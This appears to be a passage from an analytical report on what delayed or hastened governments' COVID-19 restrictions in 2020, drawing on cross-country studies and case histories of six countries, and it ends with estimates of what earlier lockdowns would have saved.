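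These regressions leave out the date of the first case. Summan and Nandi included it when they modelled whether a country acted within 30 or 45 days, and preparedness made no detectable difference. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a lockdown or school closure by between 0.975 and 1.024, depending on the version of the model, and none of these estimates was statistically significant. The income gap reversed in that model, as the previous section described.

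### Weak hospitals and old populations

Siedschlag and Yan used only one part of the same index, the score for staff and facilities in clinics, hospitals and community care centres. Their model's coefficients imply that a country that scored 20 points higher on this measure was about 45 per cent less likely to introduce its first domestic restrictions on any given day. A country where people aged 60 and over made up ten percentage points more of the population was nearly 70 per cent more likely to do so.

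Countries with more health capacity tend to have older populations (the correlation is 0.61), so the two effects would nearly cancel out in a typical rich, ageing country. This also helps explain an apparent contradiction over age. In Summan and Nandi's averages, countries with many children acted sooner, although they state the opposite in one sentence of their paper. Countries with few children are mostly rich and well connected, and the virus reached many of them early. Once Summan and Nandi controlled for other characteristics, the share of children had no clear effect.

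Fear is a natural explanation for the result on hospitals. Governments restrict contact largely to stop hospitals from overflowing, so a country with few beds and an elderly population has more reason to act at the first sign of trouble. Summan and Nandi similarly suggest that a country with plenty of hospital capacity can tolerate a higher peak of infections and may therefore wait.

But the virus also reached many countries with weak health systems late, when their governments had dozens of examples to copy. Siedschlag and Yan's variable for the days after 11 March only partly corrects for this, so late arrival may still explain some of the speed that seems to come from fear. The result might also change if their model included the 34 countries that had presumably acted by the day of their first case.

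The result for health capacity hardly changed when the analysis included the index's score for detecting and reporting outbreaks. This suggests that countries with good health systems did not look slow only because they found their first case sooner.

Neither health capacity nor age made a significant difference to when governments reached their strictest level. If fear alone explained the timing, governments with weak hospitals should have reached it sooner. The raw 12-day gap therefore seems to come mostly from when the virus arrived, though fear is a plausible reason for a smaller difference in when governments started responding.

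### Was the index measuring the wrong things?

The index ranked the United States first in the world. In a blog post, Oxfam concludes that the ranking bore no resemblance to how countries performed, and that either the measures are inadequate or politics and the memory of earlier outbreaks matter far more than the index reflects.

Governments may also have prepared for a different disease. *Hindsight is 2020?* (2021), an article in *Nature Medicine*, argues that many governments mistakenly tried to manage COVID-19 like influenza. *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies*, however, describes existing plans for pandemic influenza as decisive in countries' early responses. Both could be right, since a plan can help a ministry set up a crisis team quickly but still lead the team to choose the wrong measures.

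The problem may lie as much in how the lag is measured as in the index. The averages count only the delay before closures, travel bans and lockdowns, but a well-prepared government can try testing and contact tracing first. Summan and Nandi cite an estimate that tracers would have to reach about 70 per cent of contacts for this to work against COVID-19, and few countries could hope to do that. A government that could would have had good reason to delay closing schools, and would look slow in these data. This doesn't make the index a good predictor, but it does make a long lag before closures poor evidence of bad preparation.

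### Wealth and education in 50 countries

Richer countries look slower in *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, a study of 38 OECD members and 12 other countries published in the *Israel Journal of Health Policy Research*. The study first compared countries on one characteristic at a time, then used Cox models for each of ten measures, from selective entry restrictions to nationwide lockdown. The models measured the time from a country's hundredth local case to the day its government decided on the measure, and controlled for whether the country was in Asia, Europe or elsewhere. Governments that had not acted by 30 June 2020 stayed in the models as censored cases.

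Countries with higher income per head closed their schools later, and countries with more educated populations closed restaurants and entertainment venues later. The study concludes that countries with lower socioeconomic scores were quicker to impose social distancing. More democratic countries also took longer to lock down, with a hazard ratio of 0.35.

Starting at the hundredth confirmed case doesn't remove the effect of the date. Rich countries with many travellers and many tests will often have reached 100 cases earlier than others, and the models don't include the date when each country did. This may be why their results disagree with those of Summan and Nandi's model, which includes the date of the first case.

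The researchers also used a stepwise procedure, which kept only the characteristics that improved each model. Income, education and democracy are closely related, and with 50 countries a small difference in the data can decide which one stays. The findings that income delays school closures and that education delays restaurant closures could therefore both reflect a tendency of rich, well-educated, mostly European countries to close things later.

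Location may matter more than any of these traits. *Trading Health for Wealth* estimates that differences between continents account for about 74 per cent of the variation in how long the OECD countries and China took to reach their highest Stringency Index. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval that runs from 38 to 110 per cent, even though the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

### The countries that SARS had reached

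Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which is caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, emerged in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. By the end of 2003 the WHO had counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories. Many people have since argued that the places SARS hit took the news from Wuhan more seriously.

In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, a working paper from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) first looked for signs of that memory in Google searches. They measured the share of searches for "SARS" and "coronavirus" in 178 countries and territories outside mainland China between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most of these places had no cases. Google scales the figures so that the place with the largest share gets 100.

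The average search score for "SARS" was 2.6. It was about 6 points higher in places that recorded SARS cases in 2003 than in places that didn't, and about 14 points higher in places that recorded SARS deaths. The average for "coronavirus" was 9, and it was about 19 points higher in places with SARS deaths. Ru and colleagues controlled for trade with China, the number of COVID-19 cases, income, population and continent, so being close to China probably doesn't explain all of this. This is fairly good evidence that people in these places remembered SARS, but public searches are only indirect evidence about ministers' decisions.

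They then used OxCGRT data for 142 countries up to 10 May 2020 to see how governments reacted as their own confirmed cases rose. For each of six measures, a Cox model estimates the chance that a government would move to the strictest level on a given day, counting from its first case. More cases made this more likely everywhere, but the effect was stronger in countries with SARS deaths. For every 2.7-fold rise in cases, the chance of closing all schools went up 1.83 times in countries without SARS deaths, and in countries with them by a further 2.09 times. In terms of a doubling of cases, their estimates come to this:

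| Measure at its strictest level | Rise in daily chance when cases double, no SARS deaths | Rise in daily chance when cases double, SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| School closure | 52% | 153% |
| Workplace closure | 26% | 152% |
| Cancelled public events | 66% | 105% |
| Limits on gatherings | 11% | 40% |
| Limits on internal movement | 32% | 103% |
| International travel | 15% | 70% |

Ru and colleagues report the differences as percentages. Their figure for schools, 114.51 per cent, comes from dividing 2.09 by 1.83 and has no clear meaning.

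The table shows how sharply governments reacted to additional cases, which isn't quite the same as how soon they acted. Measuring that would also require the model's estimate for a government with SARS experience and hardly any cases, which the paper doesn't report. A government with SARS experience could have been less likely than others to close everything at ten cases but more likely at a thousand. This is plausible because Singapore, which had 33 SARS deaths, kept its restrictions low or moderate for a long time.

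The result also rests on few places. Outside mainland China, only ten recorded any SARS deaths, and Hong Kong, Canada, Taiwan and Singapore had 412 of the 425. Vietnam had five; Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had two each; and France and South Africa had one each. When Ru and colleagues left out Asia to check whether proximity to China explained the result, the experienced group shrank to Canada, France and South Africa. The effect for schools became larger, but a single death in 2003 seems unlikely to have shaped French policy. France closed its schools seven weeks after its first COVID-19 case.

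When Ru and colleagues counted every country with SARS cases, whether or not anyone had died, the effect was weaker, and it was no longer significant for public events or internal movement. That group includes Italy, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They reasonably take this as a sign that deaths have a stronger lasting effect than cases. The same pattern could also appear if the result came mainly from a handful of East and Southeast Asian governments that were alert for several reasons at once.

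Some of the governments best known for early action don't fit the SARS explanation. Japan was among the six governments that took their first measures before 13 January, but it is not on the WHO's list of places with SARS cases. South Korea had three SARS cases and no deaths. The outbreak that mattered there was Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2015, which *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* credits with helping the country cope.

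### Did other epidemics leave a memory?

A test that covers more epidemics can include many more countries. Tsuei (2020), in *How Previous Epidemics Enable Timelier COVID-19 Responses*, compiled 846 policies from 178 health systems, 37 of which had been through a major epidemic in the previous 20 years. He started from organisational memory theory, the idea that institutions keep what they learn in their routines, plans and staff. If that is right, health systems that have been through an epidemic should respond sooner to a new one, and sooner still if the earlier epidemic was large or recent.

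Systems with a past epidemic responded about six to ten days earlier than those without one. This gap appeared for the first policy of any kind, and separately for surveillance, distancing and international travel policies. The regressions controlled for region, health spending and political characteristics.

Neither the number of cases in the earlier epidemic nor the years since it made a significant difference. When Tsuei put all three variables in the same model, the effect of having had an epidemic largely lost its significance. The effect could still be real but hard to separate from the other two, since the three variables overlap heavily and only 37 systems had any epidemic to measure. But Tsuei found no sign that countries learned more from larger or more recent epidemics, so learning is only one possible explanation for the six-to-ten-day difference. Countries with recent epidemics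 may also differ in climate, region or reliance on foreign health agencies, and a control for WHO region captures these only crudely.

Lessons from past epidemics may not last. *Lessons from COVID-19 on the role of the state and the market* argues that new administrations often know little about past outbreaks and that institutions retain little from one outbreak to the next. Research on SARS vaccines and antibody tests lost much of its funding once the virus receded, although the antibody tests could also detect COVID-19. *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies* reports that governments had learned from SARS, MERS, Ebola and cholera, but it gives no dates that would show how much time this saved.

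Experience of an earlier epidemic could plausibly have sped up a government's response by about a week. That is larger than the small effect of preparedness, and it fits the reputation of East Asian governments better than the index does. The best evidence would be how officials in January 2020 used the laws, stockpiles and agencies left over from an earlier epidemic, which country averages can't show.

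### Openness to travel and trade

Most governments first responded to the news from Wuhan with border measures, so countries that depend on travel faced the hardest choice earliest. These countries are more likely to import the virus, which is a reason to restrict travel quickly. But they also have more to lose from restrictions, which might make them slower to act. Restrictions could reduce tourism and foreign student numbers, put trade agreements at risk and provoke retaliation by partners.

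Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, examined when 185 countries restricted international travel between January and October 2020. They measured openness with an index from the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, which combines 44 variables such as trade, migration, treaties, embassies and the presence of IKEA stores. OxCGRT ranks travel rules in four levels of increasing strictness: screening arrivals, quarantine, bans on some regions, and total border closure. Governments adopted the first three levels in two waves, in late January to early February and in mid-March. Nearly all the total closures came after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

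More globalised countries restricted travel later relative to their first case. But the relationship reversed when Bickley and colleagues allowed for the timing of each country's outbreak, with more globalised countries then more likely to restrict travel at any given point. The relationships with income and democracy also reversed in Summan and Nandi's model of lockdowns.

Even after the correction, globalised countries whose governments the World Bank rates as highly effective were slower to restrict travel, and they had more confirmed cases by the time they did. Bickley and colleagues ran the same analysis on domestic measures such as school closures to check whether these governments were slow at everything. The combination of openness and effectiveness made no difference there, so the hesitation seems to have been specific to travel restrictions.

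They suggest that these governments felt bound by their trade agreements, wanted to learn from others first, or trusted their health systems to cope. The last explanation matches Summan and Nandi's idea that capacity lets a government wait, but a government that trusts its health system should also be slow to close schools. Trade agreements therefore better explain a delay that appears only in border restrictions.

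Bickley and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether governments copied each other. They tried several definitions of a country's neighbours, including geographical ones, and the one based on where its tourists come from best predicted travel restrictions. Their model accounts for case numbers in those countries, which makes it less likely that governments were only reacting to infected visitors.

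Early border restrictions did not reliably predict what a government did next at home. Turkey, Italy, the United States and Israel were the first four OECD members to announce restrictions on travellers from particular countries, according to the 50-country study, and Israel's came on 1 February. Italy had a large outbreak a month later, and the United States never scored above 80 on the Stringency Index.

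Siedschlag and Yan report in their abstract that smaller and more open economies reached their highest level of response sooner, which appears to conflict with Bickley and colleagues' raw result. Both could be true, because the two studies timed different things. A trading nation might delay closing its border, which is costly for it, and compensate with strict rules at home.

However, the tables in Siedschlag and Yan's paper contradict their abstract. The coefficient for trade openness is negative, which in their model means a longer wait, whether they count from the first case or the first death. A country one standard deviation more open to trade was about a third less likely to reach its peak on a given day. Unless they coded the variable the wrong way round, more open economies were slower, which is consistent with the raw travel figures.

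The result on size does match the tables. Each doubling of a country's economy lowered its daily chance of reaching the peak by about 15 per cent. Summan and Nandi likewise found longer delays in countries with larger populations, and suspect that closures are harder to organise there. Some small countries may also have reached their peak sooner because it was low.

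## What did six governments do between the first warning and strict measures?

This section looks at six governments that differed in wealth, politics and distance from Wuhan, because averages across a hundred countries can't show what ministers knew on a given day or which options they thought they had. Taiwan and South Korea never ordered a lockdown. Italy, the United Kingdom, Rwanda and New Zealand did, all within 16 days of one another. Dates below are in 2020 unless the table gives another year.

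| Country | First confirmed case | First death | First nationwide domestic restriction | Stringency Index above 50 | Stringency Index above 80 | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 Jan | 16 Feb | 11 Feb (school term delayed) | May 2021 | Never | None |
| South Korea | 20 Jan | 20 Feb | 2 Mar (school term delayed) | Depends on coding | Depends on coding | None |
| Italy | 31 Jan | 21 Feb | 4 Mar (schools closed) | About 23 Feb | About 10 Mar | 10 Mar |
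| United Kingdom | 31 Jan | 5 Mar | 20 Mar (schools closed) | About 21 Mar | Not in the first wave | 23 Mar |
| Rwanda | 14 Mar | 31 May | 15 Mar (places of worship closed) | About 16 Mar | 22 Mar | 22 Mar |
| New Zealand | 28 Feb | 29 Mar | 16 Mar (large gatherings cancelled) | About 23 Mar | 26 Mar | 26 Mar |

The two index columns apply the OxCGRT formula to the measures each government took. The published series can differ by a few days or more, because coders had to make judgements, such as whether a rule was advice or an order. The dates give these lags, in days:

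| Country | First case to first nationwide restriction | First case to index above 50 | First case to lockdown | First death to lockdown | WHO declaration to lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 | About 480 | None | None | None |
| South Korea | 42 | Depends on coding | None | None | None |
| Italy | 33 | About 23 | 39 | 18 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | About 50 | 52 | 18 | 53 |
| Rwanda | 1 | About 2 | 8 | −70 | 52 |
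| New Zealand | 17 | About 24 | 27 | −3 | 56 |

Rwanda and the United Kingdom locked down a day apart, but Rwanda did so 8 days after its first case and the United Kingdom 52 days after. Italy was the first of the four to lock down and New Zealand the last. Italy and the United Kingdom took the same time to lock down after their first deaths, but this comparison leaves out the two weeks in which the British government watched Italy's outbreak before the first known COVID-19 death in the UK.

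### Taiwan: checks at the airport on the first day

Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control learned of the Wuhan outbreak in the early hours of 31 December 2019, when one of its doctors saw an online post about it. The same day, officials emailed the WHO to ask for information and began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. In mid-January Taiwan sent two experts to Wuhan, and they came back suspecting that the virus could pass between people. The government activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan's first confirmed case.

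Most of the measures that followed targeted arrivals. Taiwan barred residents of Hubei, the province around Wuhan, in late January, and all mainland Chinese residents from 6 February. On 27 January officials linked the national health insurance database to immigration records, so that a doctor who swiped a patient's insurance card could see whether the patient had recently been in an affected area. The government tracked the phones of people under home quarantine. It also delayed the spring school term by two weeks, rationed masks, and asked organisers to cancel large events. Restaurants and offices stayed open, and Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in all of 2020.

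The Stringency Index captures almost none of Taiwan's early response. A ban on arrivals from all of mainland China adds only 8.3 points, and quarantine with phone tracking, health checks and contact tracing add nothing. The low score accurately reflects how little Taiwan restricted daily life, but a researcher who used it to measure effort would rank one of the most active governments of January 2020 near the bottom.

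Taiwan fits the argument about memory of SARS, which killed 37 people there in 2003, better than any other country in this group. Its command centre, quarantine powers and habit of distrusting early reports from China all date from that outbreak or shortly after it. Taiwan fits badly with the idea that liberal democracies hesitate to restrict people's rights, though its measures restricted few people's rights, so the government never faced the hardest version of that choice. It came closer in May 2021, when an outbreak got past the border controls and it closed schools, entertainment venues and indoor dining. Those closures took its index above 50 for the first time, some 16 months after its first case.

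### South Korea: a test before an epidemic

In 2015, a large outbreak of MERS spread undetected through South Korea's hospitals and killed 38 people. Lawmakers then allowed regulators to approve diagnostic tests within days in an emergency, and gave health officials access to card payment and phone location data to trace contacts. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials met test manufacturers and asked them to develop kits. The regulator approved the first kit on 4 February, and laboratories were using it within days.

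The test kits were ready when the epidemic arrived. On 18 February a member of the Shincheonji church in the city of Daegu tested positive, South Korea's 31st case. Two weeks later there were more than 4,000 cases. The government raised its alert to the highest level on 23 February, opened drive-through testing centres, and asked the people of Daegu to stay at home, but did not seal the city. It then postponed the new school term, due to start on 2 March.

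Brookings' *The early days of a global pandemic*, an article written at the end of March 2020 from OxCGRT and Johns Hopkins data, counts South Korea among the countries that controlled the virus through early, strict limits on social gatherings. It says the government had cancelled public events and banned some travellers before the 100th case. Mass testing and tracing deserve much more of the credit, but the article mentions them only in passing. A researcher looking for the strictest measures in the tracker finds closures instead. The article also gives South Korea 29 days to reach 100 cases, but the Johns Hopkins series starts on 22 January, two days after the country's first case. Counting from that case, it took 31 days.

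The index is least reliable for South Korea because so much of its policy fell between advice and law. From 22 March to 19 April the government urged churches, gyms and bars to close, and those that stayed open had to follow distancing rules or risk a fine. It also asked everyone to stay at home and put off travel. Schools were shut, some arrivals were barred and there was a national information campaign. If a coder records the requests about workplaces, events, staying at home and domestic travel as recommendations, with no limit on gatherings, the index is 49. If the coder records them all as nationwide orders, with all non-essential workplaces closed and gatherings of more than ten banned, it is 82. South Korea therefore passed either both thresholds or neither in those four weeks, depending on how a volunteer coded the same measures. The stricter coding exaggerates how restricted life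 was, since 29 million people voted in a parliamentary election on 15 April.

South Korea imposed its first nationwide restriction after a lag of 42 days, which is slow by the usual definitions. It is the clearest case for the view that a long lag before closures can reflect the use of other tools instead of inaction. It also fits Tsuei's finding on past epidemics.

### Italy: from eleven towns to a whole country

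Italy's first cases were two Chinese tourists in Rome. The government suspended direct flights from China and declared a six-month state of emergency on 31 January, an earlier and firmer response than most of Europe's. Over the next three weeks, Italy confirmed only one more case, a man who had returned from Wuhan.

Testing rules explain much of that silence. Hospitals were supposed to test only patients with a link to China. On 20 February Annalisa Malara, an anaesthetist in Codogno, Lombardy, broke protocol by testing a 38-year-old man who had severe pneumonia but no such link. He tested positive. Three days later Italy had more than 100 cases, so the virus must have been spreading for some time.

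Brookings criticises Italy for still allowing public gatherings, above all a football match between Atalanta of Bergamo and Valencia. The match took place in Milan on 19 February, when Italy had three confirmed cases and no known local transmission. It may have been disastrous, but no government in Europe would have cancelled it on that evidence.

Once it had found the outbreak, the Italian government acted quickly but locally. From 23 February it sealed off eleven towns with about 50,000 inhabitants, and the northern regions closed schools and cancelled events. On 4 March it closed schools nationwide. On the night of 7 March newspapers obtained a draft decree sealing off Lombardy and 14 provinces, with about 16 million people, and crowds took trains south before it came into force. On 9 March the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, extended the rules to the whole country from the next day.

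Ministers were reluctant at every step to close areas that still seemed healthy. Business groups opposed new closures around Bergamo, an industrial area, and the government never sealed off Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, two badly affected towns there. Prosecutors later investigated Conte over that decision, and a court dismissed the case in 2023.

On 23 February, 16 days before the national lockdown, Italy's index rises from around 20 to about 70. The rules behind this rise confined fewer than one Italian in a thousand, but the tracker deducts little for partial coverage. A researcher who ignores the coverage flags will conclude that Italy became strict 23 days after its first case, although almost all Italians waited another two weeks for anything like a lockdown.

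Italy acted late relative to the stage of its outbreak, but it was the first country in Europe to take nearly every measure, so it had no neighbour to copy. It extended its restrictions from towns to regions to the whole country, which looks like a government reacting to its own outbreak, as the WHO's guidance assumed governments would. Such a response was unusual in March 2020. Pictures from Italian hospitals strongly influenced what other countries did next.

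### The United Kingdom: a lost month

In most datasets, the United Kingdom confirmed its first cases on the same day as Italy, but it locked down 13 days later. No other government in this group has had its delay examined so thoroughly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, took evidence from ministers, officials and scientists, read their messages and minutes, and published its report on core decision-making on 20 November 2025.

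In the United Kingdom, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together outside experts and government scientists, held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, nine days before the country's first confirmed case, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). But Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on the report (*Module 2 Report*). All four governments of the United Kingdom knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would be infected in the reasonable worst case, and it was becoming clear that the test and trace system could not cope with a pandemic. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday.

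UK ministers underestimated the danger partly because limited testing and weak surveillance concealed how far the virus had spread, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made this worse. The belief had some outside support, since the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world. A high score could plausibly lengthen a lag because officials who have been told that they are ready feel less need to check. Regressions on preparedness can't detect this effect.

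The options also did not include a lockdown. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE did not model the effects of a lockdown until mid-March because its members did not think the public or ministers would accept one. Ministers had not told the scientists what they were trying to achieve, which made the advice more cautious. Cheibub and colleagues describe a reluctance to encroach on rights. In Britain, this reluctance seems to have affected decisions earlier than their theory suggests, because advisers ruled out a lockdown before any minister had to defend one.

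Part of the government's explanation at the time was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions, so it was better not to start them too soon. Robert West, a psychologist on the group that advised SAGE on behaviour, told the *Independent* that behavioural science had no such concept (Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*). Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Hallett found that several teams inside government gave behavioural advice in parallel, which left nobody clearly accountable for it. It is harder to say how much the idea delayed action. Pagel is scathing about it but points out that SAGE recommended a lockdown only a few days, at most a week, before 23 March (*How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*). If the scientists had not yet asked for a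 lockdown, fatigue can't have been the main thing stopping one.

The evidence changed in the second week of March. Counsel told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the Imperial College team, emailed a Downing Street adviser a paper on when to trigger restrictions on 10 March, and was very keen for the prime minister to see it. Imperial published its forecast six days later, so British ministers had access to the team's thinking before other governments read about it. The inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that hospitals would probably be overwhelmed under the plan to slow the spread.

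On 16 March the UK government advised people to work from home, avoid social contact and isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, the mayor of London warned in a letter on 22 March that people were ignoring the advice or found it unclear, and that shopping areas had been busy all weekend. Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March.

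Hallett accepts that by then the governments had no choice but to lock down, though she holds them responsible for ending up in that position. She thinks that if the advisory measures of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary. Failing that, she believes that locking down a week sooner would have saved many lives, and that the governments should have done so. She adds that the inquiry doesn't favour lockdowns, and that governments can avoid them only by acting early.

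Critics dispute the inquiry's method and conclusion. UnHerd (2025), an opinion website, called the result predetermined, citing the inquiry's terms of reference and choice of witnesses, and complained that it had refused to consider peer-reviewed studies of whether lockdowns reduced deaths. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two longstanding sceptics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, said the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact. The statistics regulator raised a similar point about the summary. The inquiry's secretary conceded in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the summary had overstated the certainty of the deaths estimate, but he stood by the finding on timing.

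These objections concern what an earlier lockdown would have achieved. They largely leave intact the chronology, which explains the lag. The UK Government (2026) published its formal reply on 25 March 2026 and did not dispute that there had been failures. In the foreword, the government acknowledges both mistakes and successes and says ministers are acting on Hallett's findings. This concession is weak evidence that the findings are right, because a different party was in office in 2020 and the current government had little reason to defend it.

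Another reason for caution is that the inquiry's witnesses knew how events had turned out, and some had careers and reputations to protect. Hallett says the decisions must be judged by the conditions of the time, when ministers had little data and often no good option. Her strongest findings are those based on dated records, such as who met when and what SAGE had or had not modelled.

OxCGRT's daily levels capture the British sequence of advice, closures and orders well. But its index never passed 80 in the first wave, because the government left the border open. The government had also dropped its special isolation advice for travellers from the worst-affected places on 13 March. With schools shut, gatherings banned and people confined to their homes, the formula gives a score between 76 and 80, depending on how a coder treats public transport and workplaces. A study that uses 80 as its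 threshold therefore cannot measure Britain's lag that spring, despite the lockdown.

The date also depends on whether a coder works from press conferences or statutes. Johnson told people to stay at home on 23 March, but the regulations that made this compulsory in England came into force on 26 March. The inquiry found that ministers often described advice as law, and law as advice, so that even the police struggled to tell them apart.

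The inquiry also concluded that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on the government in London to lead, although they were responsible for their own public health measures. All four governments then locked down together, so the dates alone would not show who had followed whom.

### Rwanda: a lockdown at 17 cases

Rwanda confirmed its first case, a traveller from India, on 14 March. Places of worship closed the next day and schools the day after. The government suspended passenger flights on 20 March. On the night of 21 March, with 17 confirmed cases, it ordered people to stay at home, closed most shops, banned travel between towns, and shut the borders to everyone but returning residents and freight. Hardly any other government in Sub-Saharan Africa had ordered a national lockdown by then.

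Rwanda had been preparing for Ebola because of an epidemic under way since 2018 in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had trained health workers, built isolation units and screened travellers at crossing points. When news came from Wuhan, the airport in Kigali already had people and equipment for taking temperatures, and the national airline stopped flying to China at the end of January. Rwanda had recorded no Ebola cases, so it would score zero on a variable for whether a country has been through an epidemic, even though the epidemic across the border had prepared it as thoroughly as a small outbreak of its own might have.

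Ministers also had reason to act quickly because Rwanda had few intensive care beds and ventilators, so an outbreak like Italy's would have overwhelmed its hospitals much earlier. That agrees with Siedschlag and Yan's result on weak health systems. However, Rwanda's first case came three days after the WHO declared a pandemic and four days after Italy's lockdown. We therefore can't tell from the eight-day lag whether Rwanda acted quickly out of fear for its hospitals or because its outbreak began when the danger was already clear.

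Rwanda is evidence against the version of the copying argument in which governments wait for others in their own region to act, as Sebhatu and colleagues found in the OECD. Rwanda had almost no regional examples to follow, but it did not hesitate.

The tracker's date and very high score are right, but they don't measure the hardship the order caused. Many Rwandans depended on daily earnings, and the government distributed food to poor households. Police detained large numbers of people for breaking the rules, some in stadiums, and Human Rights Watch accused officers of beatings and arbitrary arrests. The lockdown probably also helped delay the first death, so the lag of minus 70 days doesn't show how quickly the government decided.

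### New Zealand: last to lock down, with few cases

New Zealand barred most travellers from China from early February and confirmed its first case on 28 February, in someone who had arrived from Iran. Its pandemic plans, like those of many countries, were written for influenza, on the assumption that the virus would eventually spread through the population and that the government's job was to slow it down.

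The ministry of health and outside scientists changed their minds over the following three weeks. In late February, a joint WHO-China mission had reported that China had sharply reduced transmission, which influenza planners had not thought possible. Epidemiologists in New Zealand argued that an island country with few cases could go further and eliminate the virus. Contact tracers were already struggling with small numbers of cases, so the government could not count on South Korea's approach.

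From then on New Zealand moved fast. It required all arrivals to isolate themselves from 16 March and closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March. On 21 March the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, introduced a scale of four alert levels and set it at two. She raised it to three on 23 March, when there were 102 cases, and reminded the public that Italy had once had 102 cases too. Level four, a strict lockdown, began just before midnight on 25 March, four days after she introduced the scale.

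New Zealand is one of the most firmly established liberal democracies in the world, and it locked down three days before its first death, which is hard to reconcile with the view that strong democracies are inherently slow. Its response fits better with the weaker finding that such governments follow others, since Ardern justified the decision by pointing to Italy. It also fits with the effect of late arrival, because New Zealand had a month longer than the United Kingdom between the WHO's declaration and its own first case. But the extra time alone doesn't explain why New Zealand aimed to do more than slow the spread, when many governments with the same weeks of warning did not. The index doesn't show which aim a government had, because the closures are the same.

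In New Zealand, too, the first death is an unreliable starting point. Doctors first thought the patient had influenza and only later tested her for COVID-19. Britain's case is more extreme. Tissue tests months later found the virus in a man from Kent who had died on 30 January, a day before the country's first confirmed case. The British lag to lockdown would be 53 days instead of 18 if counted from his death.

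For New Zealand, the tracker gives the date when people stopped leaving their homes, which is what most researchers want, rather than the date when the law required them to stay in. In August 2020 the High Court in Wellington ruled that the government's instruction to stay at home had no legal basis for the first nine days, until a new order on 3 April, although the judges considered the restriction necessary and proportionate. If the government had waited for a valid order, its lag would have been nine days longer.

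## Did acting earlier save lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom should have locked down a week earlier. If infections double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, a government that waits a week has about five times as many infections (2^(7/3)) when its restrictions begin.

A lockdown that starts with more people infected is also followed by more infections. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) fitted a transmission model to English data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies. It estimated that in the middle of the first lockdown each infected person passed the virus to an average of 0.68 others. At that rate, if 100 people have the virus when a lockdown starts, they infect 68 more, who infect 46, and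 so on until the total reaches about 310, including the first 100. If 500 people have it, the total is about 1,560. Deaths rise in the same proportion, as long as the lockdown works equally well in both cases and hospitals can cope.

The effect of acting a week earlier depends on how quickly cases double, which varied between countries. The project page for *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates that cases in South Korea would have grown by 37 per cent a day without any policies, doubling every 2.2 days. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21 per cent a day until 20 to 23 March, which means they doubled every 3.6 days.

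| Doubling time | Infections after a week's delay | Infections after two weeks' delay | Share avoided by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 days | 9.1 times as many | 82 times | 89% |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 80% |
| 3.6 days | 3.8 times | 15 times | 74% |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 62% |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 50% |
| 14 days | 1.4 times | 2 times | 29% |

Confirmed cases can also grow because a country does more tests, which makes the virus seem to spread faster than it does. Arnold and colleagues limited this problem by using only tests from hospitals and public health laboratories, where the criteria for testing stayed fairly stable.

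Infections also fall much more slowly than they rise. In England's lockdown, confirmed cases fell by about 4 per cent a day, so undoing the 3.8-fold increase from one week of unchecked growth took about 33 days. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if England had started its lockdown earlier, it would have needed 35 days instead of 69 to bring daily cases down to the same level. For the same reason, a lockdown's start date matters far more than its end date. Knock and colleagues estimated that starting a week later would have added about 84,000 deaths in the first wave. Ending the lockdown two weeks sooner would have added about 9,400 by December, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

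### Did quicker governments reach the peak sooner?

The calculation above assumes that restrictions work. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries that acted at different speeds. Ma and colleagues studied 148 countries, measuring the days from each country's first case to its highest daily case count and to a Stringency Index above 80. They controlled for region, the highest index the country reached and the period in which its government first responded. Each day sooner that a country's index passed 80 was associated with a peak in daily cases 0.65 days sooner. The figure was 0.44 days when both intervals were counted from the government's first measure instead of the first case.

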